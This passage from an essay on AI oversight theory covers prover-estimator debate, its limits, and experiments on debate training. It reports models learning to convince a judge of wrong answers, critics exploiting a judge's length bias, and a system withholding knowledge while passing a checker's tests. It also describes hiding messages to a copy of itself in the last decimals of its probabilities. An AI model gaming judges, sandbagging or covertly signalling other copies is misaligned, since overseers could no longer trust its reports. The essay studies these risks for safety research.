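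Apparent stability can also be misleading. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers it an open problem to tell whether several pieces of evidence are independent or come from one source. A prover could present the same weak evidence in many forms. Irving has pointed to a related trick, in which changing the mathematical representation of any problem produces plenty of seemingly independent evidence. The theorem therefore also requires the honest prover to know the answers to its own subclaims.

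The theorem has two further limits. It concerns an average over questions, so the judge may be wrong about any single one. And it proves only that a good estimator exists. The construction in the proof corrects the estimator step by step using the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. (The theorem in the first version was wrong. A revision of July 2026 corrected the definition of stability.)

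### A simpler protocol and some experiments

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handle the same stable arguments without requiring the opponent to give any probabilities. The first debater states which subclaims are true. The opponent either shows that the argument is too fragile, which wins the debate, or picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on the argument's structure. If the original claim is false, the opponent picks a false subclaim with probability at least $1/\rho$.

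An argument with three levels and 99 studies under each claim has 970,299 claims at the bottom. If the debater says that two thirds of the studies support each claim, one debate exposes a lie with probability at least 1/64, so about 290 debates expose it with probability 99%. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgment only by asking for verdicts can do substantially better. For these problems, then, a weak checker doesn't need calibrated beliefs.

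No published experiment seems to have trained systems with the prover-estimator protocol. The closest is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed there much longer. Training on the right answers gave 77.3%. But when critics could write at any length, they beat the solver on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward long texts, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words.

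Results with other judges vary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helped in three of five pairings of models on code and logic tasks. It helped only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its main result in its title. Irving thinks that most oversight experiments have been too small to detect hidden errors of the factoring kind, so their good results don't show that such errors are rare.

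### Knowing more than one reports

A forecaster that knows nothing about the outcomes can pass every test in a class by adjusting its forecasts in response to the tests. It is also possible to pass while withholding knowledge. Suppose a system can compute remote digits of π that its checker can't, and it reports a 10% probability whenever the checker asks whether one of them is a 7. If the digits look random to the checker, these reports pass all the checker's tests.

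The system could send the answers to a copy of itself by reporting 10.01% for a 7 and 10.00% for anything else. The last decimal would look like noise to the checker. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a similar danger in debate, where a prover could hide information in its subclaims.

Scoring the reports later helps if somebody can compute the digits by then. Fully honest reports would then get a better Brier score than always reporting 10%, so training on this score rewards a system for reporting what it knows. But this works only for questions that somebody eventually settles. A system that can recognise those questions could be honest about them and vague about the rest.

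Debate replaces the weak checker with a strong opponent that is rewarded for finding errors. The tests can then include any that the opponent can compute, but only if the opponent uses its ability. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore asks for separate evidence that a model isn't passing up substantial rewards during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) goes further and argues that theories of oversight should start from what training can teach a model, rather than what a judge could verify.

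### Do results about the limit matter in practice?

There is good reason to doubt that AI systems meet these standards. A logical inductor could have made exactly the same forecasts as ChatGPT on the 87 conjectures, since its guarantees allow any errors on a finite list. The bounds for prover-estimator debate are explicit but enormous. With nine subclaims per level, $\rho=2$, five levels, questions of 1,000 bits, $\eta$ equal to 1% of the honest prover's payoff, and the bound's unspecified constant set to 1, the bound for a single debate is about $6\times10^{21}$ calls to the prover, while the complete argument has only 59,049 steps. The bound drops below the length of the argument at about 63 levels, when the argument has some $10^{60}$ steps. A trained estimator might need far fewer calls, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

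The case for such guarantees doesn't depend on those numbers. UK AISI expects them to be one part of an argument that a system is safe, alongside tests of its behaviour and its internal workings. A proof can show which assumptions a method needs, and researchers can then test those assumptions in experiments. Stability is an example, because nobody had a precise condition for when hidden errors defeat a debate until researchers trying to prove a theorem needed one.

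The theories have been most useful so far as a source of tests and repairs that work on finite data. Fedorova and colleagues' search for biased groups comes directly from the theory of multicalibration and improved predictions on questions outside the training data. Andrews and Sarkar's measure comes from de Finetti's theorem and can be used to find faults in forecasts whose outcomes are still unknown. For experiments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend having both debaters state probabilities for each step of an argument and updating the estimator several times for every update of the prover.
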